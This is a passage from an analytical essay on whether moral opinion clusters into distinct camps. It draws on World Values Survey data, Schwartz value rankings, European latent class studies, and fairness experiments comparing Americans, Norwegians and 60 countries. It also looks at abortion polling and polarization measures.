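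Critics can also object that comparing countries neglects the variation within them. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Regions of India are thus about as far apart as the United States and Japan, and a sample from one Indian city is a much poorer guide to India than a sample from one American city is to the United States. These figures compare whole regions, however, and people within a region can disagree even where regions barely differ, as American liberals and conservatives do.

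Sampling has improved in some respects. The original moral foundations questionnaire relied heavily on visitors to one website, while its successor drew on 25 populations, and online services now make it easier to recruit samples that match a country's population. But in 2020 Muthukrishna and colleagues still described the psychological literature as overwhelmingly WEIRD. In Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us*, Muthukrishna says that cross-cultural psychologists often recruit whoever is easy to reach online, which yields participants from many countries who are only superficially diverse. Kupfer and colleagues noted in 2026 that research on whether people judge relatives and friends more leniently than strangers comes largely from Western societies, where norms of impartiality are strong. They suspect that favoritism would be stronger in cultures that emphasize loyalty more.

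## Countries and individuals in the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey relies less on people who are easy to reach than most research on values does, and each national sample is meant to represent the country's adult population. Since 1981 it has surveyed about 450,000 adults in 105 countries, in seven waves. The values of people in different countries overlap much more than the survey's best-known map suggests, although distant countries now differ greatly on some questions, mostly about sexuality and family. The map shows each country as one dot and groups the dots into zones with names such as "Confucian" and "African-Islamic", which gives the impression of a world divided into a few moral civilizations.

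### How ten questions became a map

The survey questions closest to moral judgment ask respondents to rate acts such as taking a bribe, divorce, abortion, prostitution, homosexuality and euthanasia on a ten-point scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Other questions cover religion, trust, politics and what children should learn at home. Each wave draws new respondents, so researchers can follow countries over time but not individuals. Collection methods also vary. World Values Survey's *WV6 Results By Country* (2019) describes fieldwork in which people received a 28-page booklet by post and could answer on paper or online, which is more private than talking to an interviewer.

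The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the map. They average each country's answers to each of ten questions, then apply factor analysis, which finds a small number of underlying scores that account for how the averages rise and fall together. The analysis produces two scores, which are the map's axes.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Countries are near the traditional end if their people consider God very important, want children to learn obedience and faith rather than independence, reject abortion, are proud of their nation, and favor more respect for authority. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. At the survival end, according to Vivid Maps, people put economic and physical security first, are not very happy, think homosexuality is never justifiable, would not sign a petition, and think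 you have to be very careful about trusting others.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) states that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. That holds for countries at most. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI systems adapt to users' values, reports that the two dimensions explain 70 to 75 percent of the variance *between countries*. If a fifth of all variance on the ten questions lay between countries, the map would capture only about 15 percent of the differences among people, even if it placed every country accurately.

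The dots on the map follow from the data, but Inglehart drew the borders of the zones by hand, guided by the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations with different religions and histories. As a result, World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* (2020) has zones named after a philosophy (Confucian), a region (Latin America) and a combination of continent and religion (African-Islamic). The African-Islamic zone includes mostly Christian countries such as Zambia and Rwanda alongside Egypt and Pakistan. When Awad and colleagues compared their Moral Machine clusters with the map, they were comparing them partly with religious history.

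The borders are not arbitrary, though. Countries with similar religions give similar answers even after allowing for wealth and location, and neighboring countries resemble each other more than they did forty years ago. But as with the Moral Machine clusters, countries can resemble each other in these ways without any gaps between the zones.

### How much do the people overlap?

In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2011) defended comparing countries by their averages, arguing that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". They drew an ellipse on the map to show the average standard deviation within countries, and it covered a tiny part of the map.

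Other data do not support the claim that differences between countries dwarf those within them. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) dispute it in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, citing earlier work by two of them on a different set of values. In that work, European countries' averages were much less than two standard deviations apart. Two normal distributions with the same spread overlap by 32 percent when their averages are two standard deviations apart, and by 62 percent when they are one apart. (The overlap is the share of people in one country who could be paired with someone in the other who gives the same answer.) Muthukrishna and colleagues based a measure of cultural distance on the World Values Survey, and even between the United States and Egypt, the between-group share of variation was only 23 percent. It would be far above half if the claim were true.

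Fischer and Schwartz (2011) ran the broadest test in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, using three datasets with different questionnaires: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. In all three, they found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values, such as obedience and politeness, looked like good candidates for values shared within countries but not between them. They also ruled out the possibility that national differences were hidden because people rate themselves relative to their neighbors or because nations use rating scales differently.

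In these results, most values fall well below the 50 percent threshold for two equal groups, but the figure depends on the subject. In answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries, values about religion and sexuality vary substantially between cultures, while economic values vary much less.

Divorce is one of the questions on which countries differ most. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average answer was 0.74 in Australia's most recent survey and 0.15 in Pakistan's. This gap limits how many people in the two countries could have given the same answer. Suppose we pair Australians with Pakistanis from equally large samples, and a share *s* of the pairs gave the same answer. The gap between the averages is the average difference within pairs, which is 0 for the matching pairs and at most 1 for the rest. The gap of 0.59 therefore cannot exceed 1 − *s*, so *s*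 is at most 41 percent.

If the two populations were equally large, at least 35 percent of the variance would lie between them. That minimum assumes that everyone chose one end of the scale or the other, which spreads people out as much as these averages allow. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 0.3 in each country, the averages would be 1.97 standard deviations apart and the between-country share would be 49 percent, almost exactly at the limit for two peaks. (The limit applies to normal distributions and is only a rough guide on a scale with fixed ends.)

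Australia and Pakistan are an extreme pair. Canada and Hong Kong averaged 0.74 and 0.44 on homosexuality around 2020, and with the same standard deviation, the difference between them would account for 20 percent of the variance. Because countries like these fall between the extremes, the world's answers could form a long slope or plateau even if the answers from Australia and Pakistan alone would form two peaks.

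### The value ranking that most nations share

Magun and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that guides a person's life across situations, and distinguishes ten types. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. *Openness to change* (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) is opposite *conservation* (security, conformity and tradition). *Self-transcendence* (benevolence toward people close to you and universalism toward everyone) is opposite *self-enhancement* (achievement and power). The theory covers more than morality, since someone can rate pleasure or wealth highly without thinking it morally good.

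In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for what nations have in common. Respondents rated 56 or 57 specific values, such as honesty and social power, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The main evidence came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations. Schwartz and Bardi then checked the results with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 college students in 54.

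Benevolence came first in all three sets, followed by self-direction and universalism. Security, conformity and achievement were in the middle, and power was last. To measure agreement, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten average ratings with the averages across all the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. They argue that nations agree because every society needs people to cooperate within families and small groups, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage helpfulness and honesty, while the pursuit of power threatens the group.

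The correlations are high, but they are between national averages, and averaging removes most of the disagreement among individuals. Suppose a ranking shared by all humanity explains 20 percent of the variation in how a person rates the ten values, and the rest is individual. The ratings of two people picked at random would then correlate at 0.2. Averaging over 200 people in each country would reduce the variance of the individual part from 0.8 to 0.004, so two national averages would correlate at 0.2/0.204, or 0.98. National averages can therefore match almost perfectly even when few citizens hold the ranking they show.

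The main exception was Africa. The averages of Black African samples correlated with the worldwide ranking at only 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, while each African nation correlated with the rest of the region at 0.92 and 0.94. These respondents put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. No other region with at least five nations had samples that matched each other much more closely than they matched the worldwide ranking.

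At the level of countries, a second peak would be a group of nations that agree closely with each other and less with everyone else. The evidence is thin, since it comes from five or six African nations, all represented by teachers and students. In some samples, including ones from Nigeria, Uganda and Fiji, the answers did not clearly distinguish several of the ten value types, which suggests that people found the abstract questionnaire hard to use. Schwartz and Bardi think this difficulty partly explains the low correlations, but they consider the alternative ranking too consistent to be noise.

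### Five kinds of Europeans

Researchers have to sort individuals by their whole set of answers to find out whether people, as opposed to nations, fall into types. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2014), in *Schwartz values in Europe*, did this with latent class analysis for 55,532 people from 29 countries in the European Social Survey. Respondents read 21 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to be rich, and said how much each person was like them. They did not use where respondents lived to form the classes, and the analysis produced five.

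- **Growth** (17 percent) combines the strongest preferences for openness over conservation and for self-transcendence over self-enhancement. 
- **Strong social focus** (17 percent) gives great weight to helping people and also to security and tradition. 
- **Strong personal focus** (18 percent) favors openness and values success and wealth about as much as concern for others. 
- **Weak personal focus** (22 percent) has no clear preference between openness and conservation. 
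- **Weak social focus** (26 percent) prefers conservation to openness more than any other class.

The next table gives the estimated percentage of people in each class, adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, for some of the countries that differ most.

| Country | Growth | Strong social | Strong personal | Weak personal | Weak social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 52 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 17 |
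| Sweden | 47 | 4 | 12 | 25 | 12 |
| France | 47 | 26 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Portugal | 15 | 6 | 9 | 49 | 21 |
| Poland | 7 | 13 | 9 | 22 | 49 |
| Latvia | 4 | 10 | 42 | 21 | 24 |
| Turkey | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 28 |
| Russia | 0 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 35 |

The Growth class is common in northwestern Europe and nearly absent in Russia and Turkey. Every other class appears in all 29 countries. Even Sweden and Russia overlap by 53 percent, so about half of Swedes could be paired with a Russian in the same class.

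These percentages imply that differences between countries account for about 17 percent of the variance in who belongs to the Growth class, if every country counts equally and membership is treated as a yes/no variable. The figure is 4 to 5 percent for each of the other four classes and about 7 percent for all five together. Most of the variation in class membership is therefore within European countries.

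### Are the classes peaks or slices?

It is not certain that there are five classes. Two of the researchers had earlier used k-means on the same 21 questions to divide Europeans into four clusters. The 2013 version by Magun and colleagues had six classes in 33 countries, and their 2016 article, *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, has five. If the data contained well-separated peaks, we would expect different methods to find the same ones.

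The fit statistics of the five-class study also suggest a continuum. Magun and colleagues stopped at five classes because adding a sixth did not significantly improve the fit in a statistical test. But on the Bayesian information criterion, a common score for choosing the number of classes, the model improved with every added class up to the eighth, the last they tried. The gain was 128,509 points for the second class, 15,242 for the fifth and still 8,050 for the eighth. Steady but shrinking gains are typical when a model approximates a continuum with more and narrower classes, although eight or more real types could also produce them.

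Class membership also changes gradually with education. For Belgium, the model predicts that the probability of belonging to the Growth class is 21 percent for people with 5 years of education, 29 percent with 10, 38 percent with 15 and 48 percent with 20. This pattern would be expected if education moved people along a continuum, past a boundary the model had drawn, or if it made them more likely to switch from one distinct type to another.

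In the six-class version, the largest class, with 38 percent of Europeans, has mostly intermediate scores and weak preferences. This class could be a dense center surrounded by smaller groups with stronger views, which would mean one peak, but it may be partly a product of how people fill in questionnaires. Magun and colleagues warn that its members may simply tend to give similar ratings to everything. They adjusted for such habits in the five-class study, and no class of that size remained.

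Dividing the World Values Survey's own respondents into types raises the same problem. Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 of them into the four quadrants of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Forty-one percent were traditional with survival values, 29 percent secular with self-expression values, 17 percent secular with survival values and 13 percent traditional with self-expression values. The two largest groups are in opposite corners, but an oval distribution with one peak would give almost the same percentages if individuals' two scores correlated at about 0.6, so the percentages don't show that the respondents form two camps.

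*A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) divided each of 247 national samples from 105 countries into two clusters. It used 14 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, six of which asked whether an act was justifiable. Questions about abortion and homosexuality were among those that divided the clusters most, and economic questions divided them less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clusters' average positions were 0.18 apart, while members were on average 0.20 from the center of their own cluster.

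Young and colleagues wanted to measure how polarized countries are, not to test whether two camps exist, and their method always returns two clusters. Cutting a normal distribution in half at its peak also produces two groups, with averages 1.6 standard deviations apart, even though no gap separates them. They found that less developed countries usually have a large, culturally conservative cluster and a small liberal one, while in the most developed countries the liberal cluster is normally larger. Each country might contain two camps whose sizes change with development, or it might have a single skewed distribution of opinion, which in poorer countries is concentrated near "never justifiable" and has a thin tail that the algorithm separates as a minority.

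Latent class studies of moral foundations deal with explicitly moral concerns, but they don't all classify people. One such study, in Martins Martinho Bessa (2022), *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, sorted legal narratives by the moral foundations that appeared in them and the outcomes of the cases, and found three clusters of cases.

### When answers pile up at the ends of the scale

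The justifiability questions allow ten answers, so they could show whether many people hold intermediate views, but published comparisons usually report only averages. An average near the center, such as Canada's 0.49 for homosexuality around 2000, could come from many people choosing middle answers or from people splitting between opposite ends of the scale.

An average near one end of the scale is more informative about individual answers. Pakistan's average on divorce is 0.15. Every answer except the three at the "never" end is worth at least 0.33, so at least 55 percent of respondents must have chosen one of those three.

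Such a pile can form even if the underlying opinions have no peak there. Someone who is mildly sure that abortion is never justifiable and someone who considers it one of the worst crimes both have to choose 1. Suppose attitudes are normally distributed around the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points (half the scale's length), and everyone whose attitude lies beyond an end chooses that end. Then 19 percent choose 1 and 19 percent choose 10, while about 7 percent choose each of 2 and 9, and about 9 percent choose each of 5 and 6. The histogram has three peaks, although the underlying attitudes have only one. In a sample of thousands, the dip test would reject the hypothesis of a single peak.

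Some people prefer strong answers whatever the question, which can add to the piles of answers at the ends of a scale. In the six-class study of Europeans, one class of 9 percent had preferences twice as strong on average as those of the largest class. But as Magun and colleagues point out, a habit of answering strongly does not determine which values a person rates high. Similarly, it cannot explain why Pakistanis gather near "never" on divorce and Australians do not. The side of the scale on which people gather is good evidence of their opinion, but how many choose the very end depends partly on the scale.

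Researchers could separate the two by asking about abortion in a range of circumstances, such as after rape, for medical reasons or because of poverty. The answers would distinguish people who reject it in every case from people who reject it in most. If there were a real gap between two camps, few people would accept abortion in some cases and reject it in others.

### Values since 1981

Globalization has not made the world's values more alike. Forty questions about values appear in all seven waves of the survey, and among the 76 countries that took part more than once, national averages moved apart on 27 of them. They diverged most on homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. The standard deviation of country averages grew by 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for children's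 obedience.

Most of this comes from rich Western countries. On these seven questions, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa hardly changed. Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and latest surveys to ask, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Wealth alone does not explain the split. Income per person doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, yet the gap between their average answers on homosexuality grew by half.

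An increase of 141 percent in the standard deviation multiplies the variance between countries by 5.8. If the variance within countries stayed the same, a between-country share that started at 5 percent would have risen to 23 percent, and only a share that started above about 15 percent would have passed 50 percent. The increase may be exaggerated, because the first wave covered far fewer countries than later ones. Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values moved apart between the first two decades, but the differences between countries did not change significantly after that. For the seven most divergent questions, the increase also leveled off after the fifth wave. The eighth wave, planned for 2024 to 2026, should show whether the increase has resumed.

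There is no such trend within countries, as disagreement among citizens has grown in some and shrunk in others. Young and colleagues found that the distance between their two clusters has increased very slightly since 1999, by 0.0008 a year on the scale from 0 to 1. The spread within each cluster has also increased, so they see no clear evidence of growing polarization worldwide.

Countries whose citizens agree most with each other tend to have views furthest from those of the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway, for example, have a relatively strong consensus on divorce and abortion. But when Magun and colleagues sorted people into classes by their overall values, Nordic and Western European countries had a more even mix of classes than post-communist ones. People in a country can agree about divorce and still disagree about how much security, success or tradition should matter in life.

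Across countries, the trend fits a lopsided distribution better than a division into separate civilizations. On all 40 questions combined, poorer and middle-income countries are close together, while rich countries, especially Western ones, form a thinner tail on one side. If the gap on sexuality and family kept growing, the Western end of this tail could become a separate peak. That peak would be small at most if we counted people instead of countries, because most people live elsewhere.

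## Fairness choices and contested issues, where opinion may split

People who agree that fairness matters can still disagree about whether to share equally, reward the better worker, or leave everyone with what they have. These rules lead to different answers, and few answers in between are natural choices, so responses are more likely to form separate peaks here than on most moral questions. Two peaks appear when Americans and Norwegians divide money that a stranger won by luck. Opinion on public controversies such as abortion is less cleanly divided than it appears in yes/no surveys.

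### Dividing six dollars between two strangers

In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians who roughly matched their countries' adults on age, gender and region. The researchers had already hired workers online for small tasks and paired them, initially assigning $6 to one worker and nothing to the other. Each participant, or *spectator*, decided how to divide the money between the workers in one real pair, in whole dollars. Spectators had no money of their own at stake, so their choices are better evidence of what they consider fair than choices that also affect people's own earnings.

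The researchers randomly assigned spectators to one of three conditions. Under *luck*, a lottery had determined who got the $6. Under *merit*, the more productive worker had received it. The third condition also used a lottery, but every dollar that reached the loser cost the winner two.

| Condition | Country | Equal split | In between | Everything to the first worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | United States | 54% | 17% | 29% |
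| Luck | Norway | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Merit | United States | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| Merit | Norway | 36% | 52% | 13% |
| Luck, costly sharing | United States | 58% | 11% | 31% |
| Luck, costly sharing | Norway | 76% | 6% | 18% |

Almås and colleagues report the figures for equal splits in every condition and the last-column figure for luck. The other figures are approximations calculated from their averages. The middle column includes the very few spectators who gave more to the worker who had started with nothing.

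When luck determined the workers' earnings, choices peaked at two extremes, an equal split and a 6–0 division. Almås and colleagues measure inequality as the difference between the two workers' incomes divided by their total, so an equal split scores 0 and a 6–0 division scores 1. The American average of 0.36 is misleading because it is close to the 0.33 of a 4–2 division, yet at most 17 percent of Americans chose anything between the extremes.

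When earnings depended on merit, about half the spectators in each country chose an intermediate division, and the averages imply that most of them chose 4–2. In Norway, 4–2 was probably the most common choice. In the United States, it was about as common as leaving the better worker with everything, and few people chose 5–1, so the distribution probably still had two peaks. The same public can therefore include very few people who choose intermediate options on one fairness question and many who do on another.

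The costly condition tests whether people balance fairness against waste. In the researchers' model, a spectator gives the second worker a share *y* of the total:

*y* = *m* − *c*/*β*

Here *m* is the share the spectator considers fair, *c* is the cost of redistribution, and *β* is the weight given to fairness. When redistribution is free, *c* is 0 and the choice reveals *m*. When it is costly, spectators who consider half fair should give somewhat less than half. But about as many spectators split the money equally as when redistribution was free. Many people seem to treat equality as a rule rather than as one goal among several, although the experiment could not detect small adjustments because the next option after an equal split was 4–1.

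Norwegians and Americans differ considerably in how much inequality they accept, but people within each country differ more. Country and condition together explain only 9 percent of the variance in the inequality that spectators chose. Adding income, education, gender, age and politics raises this to 12 percent. Conservatives accepted more inequality than others in both countries, but Norwegian conservatives (0.32 on average) accepted less than Americans who were not conservative (0.40).

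### How three fairness types come out of single choices

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views. *Egalitarians* consider both kinds of inequality unfair. *Meritocrats* accept inequality due to productivity but not to luck. *Libertarians*, in the narrow sense used here, accept both. A person's type depends on what she would do under luck and under merit, but each spectator faced only one condition. The researchers therefore estimated how common each type is without identifying anyone's type:

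- The egalitarian share is the percentage who split equally under merit.
- The libertarian share is the percentage who gave everything to the lucky worker under luck.
- The meritocratic share is the percentage who favored the productive worker under merit, minus the percentage who favored the lucky worker under luck.

| Type | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15% | 36% |
| Meritocratic | 38% | 43% |
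| Libertarian | 29% | 14% |
| Other | 18% | 8% |

These estimates depend on assumptions about choices nobody observed. For example, Almås and colleagues assume that anyone who splits equally under merit would also do so under luck. This is plausible, since rewarding luck but not productivity would be odd, but the data alone don't establish it. In the United States, 15 percent split equally under merit and 54 percent under luck. If the same people had faced both conditions, anywhere from 0 to 15 percent could have split equally in both. In Norway, where the figures were 36 and 78 percent, the range is 14 to 36 percent.

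Almost everyone in the "other" category gave the lucky worker more than half but not everything. They may believe that luck entitles someone to a modest advantage, or they may be undecided between two rules. Either way, the scheme has no name for the position between its types, so classifying 87 percent of spectators does not show that people form three separate camps.

### Equal splits as round numbers

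An equal split is easy to think of and defend. Someone who believes a lottery winner should keep $3.40 had to choose between $3 and $4 in this experiment, and may well have settled on $3, the equal split. Some of the height of the peak at equality therefore comes from the options. The peak at the other end could also be inflated, because a spectator who doesn't want to interfere, or doesn't care, would leave the money alone.

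The options cannot explain the whole pattern, though. Spectators had the same seven options in both conditions, yet 54 percent of Americans split the money equally under luck and only 15 percent did under merit. Spectators who left more inequality were also more opposed to equalizing incomes in society when asked afterwards, which suggests they were not merely inattentive.

Another limitation is that spectators knew which worker had been more productive but not by how much. A spectator who believes in proportional pay would choose 4–2 if they thought one worker had completed twice as many tasks as the other, but 3–3 if they thought the numbers were almost equal. Some of the disagreement under merit may therefore reflect different guesses about the workers' productivity rather than different principles.

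The *ultimatum game* provides evidence from societies where an equal split is not the usual choice. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. According to Henrich (2000), the most common offer in industrial societies is typically 50 percent, the average is 40 to 50 percent, and people often reject offers below 20 percent.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, report results from the same game in 15 small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the average offer was 26 percent, and 72 percent of offers were either 15 or 25 percent. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, the average offer in a large camp was 40 percent and the most common was half. In smaller Hadza camps, the average was 27 percent and the most common offer was 20 percent. Half is as round a number for the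 Machiguenga as for anyone else, so being round does not make it the most common offer everywhere.

A proposer may be generous only to avoid rejection, so these offers are not pure judgments of fairness. Machiguenga players rejected one of 21 offers, so low offers were safe there, but players in the large Hadza camp rejected four of the five lowest offers. The samples are also small. That camp had 26 offers, and about seven people (28 percent) made the most common one. The results show that the typical offer differs between societies, but there are too few offers to establish how many peaks each society's distribution has.

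### The same choice in sixty countries

The spectator experiment avoids the problem of strategic offers, and the same research group later ran it with a much larger population. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) added it to the Gallup World Poll, which interviewed about 65,000 people in 60 countries that together have 80 percent of the world's population. The samples were nationally representative, and the workers came from the same online pool in every country.

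This version offered only three divisions (6–0, 4.5–1.5 and 3–3), so it cannot show whether 4–2 is as popular elsewhere as it seems to be under merit in Norway and the United States. Someone who favors 4–2 has to choose a more equal or less equal division, and one intermediate option is not enough to show how opinion is distributed between 6–0 and 3–3.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) finds that the meritocratic view is most common in the Western world, but that the egalitarian and libertarian views have substantial support in many countries. Most of the disagreement between countries is about luck. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, the majority in China and India opposed redistributing money that someone had gained by chance. The majority position on this question differs between countries, whereas in the Moral Machine countries mostly differed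 in the size of the majority on the stronger preferences.

People nearly everywhere accepted more inequality when it came from merit rather than luck. In the 2020 results, replacing luck with merit raised average inequality by 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1, while making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.05. But the effect of merit was much smaller in China and India, where many people already accepted inequality due to luck.

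Countries may differ because their people hold different principles or because they understand the lottery differently. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and see a purpose in every event. A spectator who thinks the winner was meant to win may not regard the prize as arbitrary. She would count as a libertarian in the experiment, even though she agrees with a meritocrat that people should get what they deserve.

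The difference between Norway and China also appears when the recipients are children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway could redistribute a reward between two children who had done the same task. The Norwegians were far more inclined to equalize. The proportion of people holding each view also varies between social groups within a country. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) found fewer strict meritocrats among US business students than in the broader US population.

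### Family, friends and strangers

The spectators divided money between two strangers, so their choices did not involve a common source of moral conflict, which is whether people owe more to those close to them. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) studied this in *Universalism*, using the 2020 Gallup World Poll of about 64,000 respondents in 60 countries. Interviewers asked each person to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two people with the same standard of living. Two questions paired a random stranger from the respondent's country with someone closer, such as a relative, friend, neighbor or person of the same religion. A third paired a compatriot with someone from anywhere in the world.

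About 26 percent of respondents split the money equally every time. Another 17 percent gave the stranger no more than a fifth of it across the questions. The other 57 percent fell between these groups or varied their answers. The responses have a clear peak at equal treatment, perhaps partly because $500 is a round number, but show no sign of a gap between the two groups. Respondents also favored family members more than people of their own ethnicity or religion.

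The average share given to the stranger ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. If the country averages are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is 5.8 percentage points. The standard deviation across individuals must be at least 9.6 points, even if everyone outside the two extreme groups gave exactly the average amount. Differences between countries therefore account for at most about 36 percent of the variance, and probably much less, because the 57 percent of people outside the extreme groups surely did not all give the same amount.

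The study also undermines the idea of a worldwide divide between cosmopolitans and traditionalists. Well-educated city dwellers favor strangers more than other people in their country do in Western Europe, the United States and Australia, but less elsewhere. In rich Western countries, people who treat strangers equally also tend to support immigration, redistribution and aid to the global poor. These links are half as strong in rich countries outside the West, and in poorer countries, whether people treat strangers equally explains very little of their political views. Western debates can therefore suggest that there are two coherent moral camps, even though most of the world does not combine these opinions in the same way.

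### Four meanings of polarization

Whether opinions combine into camps is also one of the questions in research on public controversies. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, separated four things that people mean by polarization:

- *Dispersion* is how far apart opinions are, measured by their variance.
- *Bimodality* is how far opinions gather in two separate positions.
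- *Constraint* is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts her opinions on others.
- *Consolidation* is how far opinions differ between social groups, such as parties or religions.

A society can have bimodality, constraint or consolidation without the other two. Only bimodality directly concerns the number of peaks in answers to one question. Constraint determines whether splits on many questions divide people into the same two camps, and consolidation corresponds to the share of variance that lies between groups.

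DiMaggio and his coauthors measured bimodality with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, 1.8 for a flat one and 1 for two equal camps at opposite points. Kurtosis detects an evenly divided public better than a small, distinct minority. If 90 percent of people are at one point and 10 percent at another, it is about 8, even though there are still two peaks and nobody in between.

DiMaggio and his coauthors analyzed two decades of American surveys and found little evidence that opinion on most social issues had become more polarized. The main exceptions were attitudes to abortion and the growing differences between Democrats and Republicans. Their data end in the 1990s, so they don't show how divided Americans are today.

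### Abortion and the missing middle

Abortion is a good test because the General Social Survey has asked Americans since the 1970s whether a legal abortion should be possible in each of several circumstances. Over most of that period, nearly nine in ten respondents said yes if the pregnancy seriously endangered the woman's health, and about three quarters or more said yes after rape. Support was usually between a third and a half for reasons such as poverty, or for any reason the woman might have.

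These percentages alone show that many people hold a middle position. If 88 percent accept abortion to protect the woman's health and 45 percent accept it for any reason, at least 43 percent accept it in the first case but not the second. A survey with only the second question would show a nearly even split and would group these people with those who would forbid abortion even to protect the woman's health.

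Counting the circumstances in which each person would allow abortion gives a more detailed scale, but the choice of circumstances can create peaks. The survey asks about three grave circumstances (danger to health, rape and a serious defect in the baby) and several less grave ones. Anyone who would allow abortion only in the grave circumstances will score exactly three. If the survey included intermediate cases, such as a moderate risk to health, some of these people would score higher and the peak would flatten. The questions also concern what the law should allow, and someone can consider an abortion wrong without wanting to ban it.

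In *Global Views on Morality*, the Pew Research Center (2014) asked respondents in 40 countries whether each of eight behaviors was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The median share across countries who chose "unacceptable" was 78 percent for extramarital affairs, 59 percent for homosexuality, 56 percent for abortion and 14 percent for contraception. The third option usefully separates people who approve of a behavior from people who don't regard it as a moral question, but it is not a midpoint between the other two, so the responses cannot show whether many people consider abortion only slightly wrong.

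The survey found some of the largest differences between countries in any research on moral opinion when it asked about homosexuality. In Ghana, 98 percent called it unacceptable, compared with 6 percent in Spain. If the two populations were equally large, 85 percent of the variance in this answer would be between the countries. The figure is 7 percent for Americans and Norwegians deciding whether to equalize a lottery prize. But other countries fall between the extremes of Ghana and Spain, as they do in the World Values Survey's answers on divorce and homosexuality.

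### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

Surveys about abortion and homosexuality cover issues already known to divide people. Ordinary disputes, such as whether to skip a sister's wedding or charge a friend for gas, may divide people differently. On a popular Reddit forum, people describe such conflicts and ask strangers who was in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collected 625,000 judgments of 32,000 of these stories and kept the distribution of verdicts for each story, not just the winning verdict.

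That is about 20 judgments per story, too few to measure near-unanimity well. If 90 percent of all readers would blame the narrator, 20 independent judges would all do so only 12 percent of the time, so counting unanimous stories would miss many cases of broad agreement. But commenters can read each other's verdicts before giving their own, which may make agreement look stronger than it is. The stories are also not a random sample of daily life, because people seldom ask strangers about conduct that everyone around them considers fine.

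Readers may split over a verdict for several reasons. They may disagree about a principle, such as whether family obligations outweigh a promise to a friend. They may agree on the principle but fill in missing facts differently, such as how much harder one worker tried. Or most may think both parties are slightly at fault but have to choose one to blame. Only the first case is a disagreement about values, and even then readers could differ only in degree.

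### Which questions split

Opinion tends to converge when every widely held rule leads to the same answer. A serious, deliberate and unprovoked harm, for example, violates nearly all of them. With a lottery prize, equality favors sharing it and respect for existing holdings favors leaving it alone, and spectators chose one or the other. When the prize was awarded for merit, a 4–2 division partly satisfied both equality and productivity, and far more people chose a division in between. Whether two rival rules produce two peaks therefore also depends on whether people see a compromise that makes sense to them.

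Opinion splits more readily over whole categories of behavior than over particular cases. "Abortion" covers cases that nearly nine in ten Americans would permit and others that about half would not, so a person's answer depends partly on which case they have in mind. Adding details can move people out of the apparent camps, as happens when the General Social Survey specifies the circumstances of an abortion. It can also divide people who seemed to agree, if they approve of the same rule but apply it differently.

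Countries differ most over sexuality and unearned gains. Religious rules may condemn a sexual act that many people elsewhere consider harmless. When gains are unearned, people may disagree about whether chance leaves anyone with a claim. Both disagreements are about whether there is a wrong to correct, which is harder to settle by compromise than how serious a wrong is.

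## What it would mean for moral judgment to have no center

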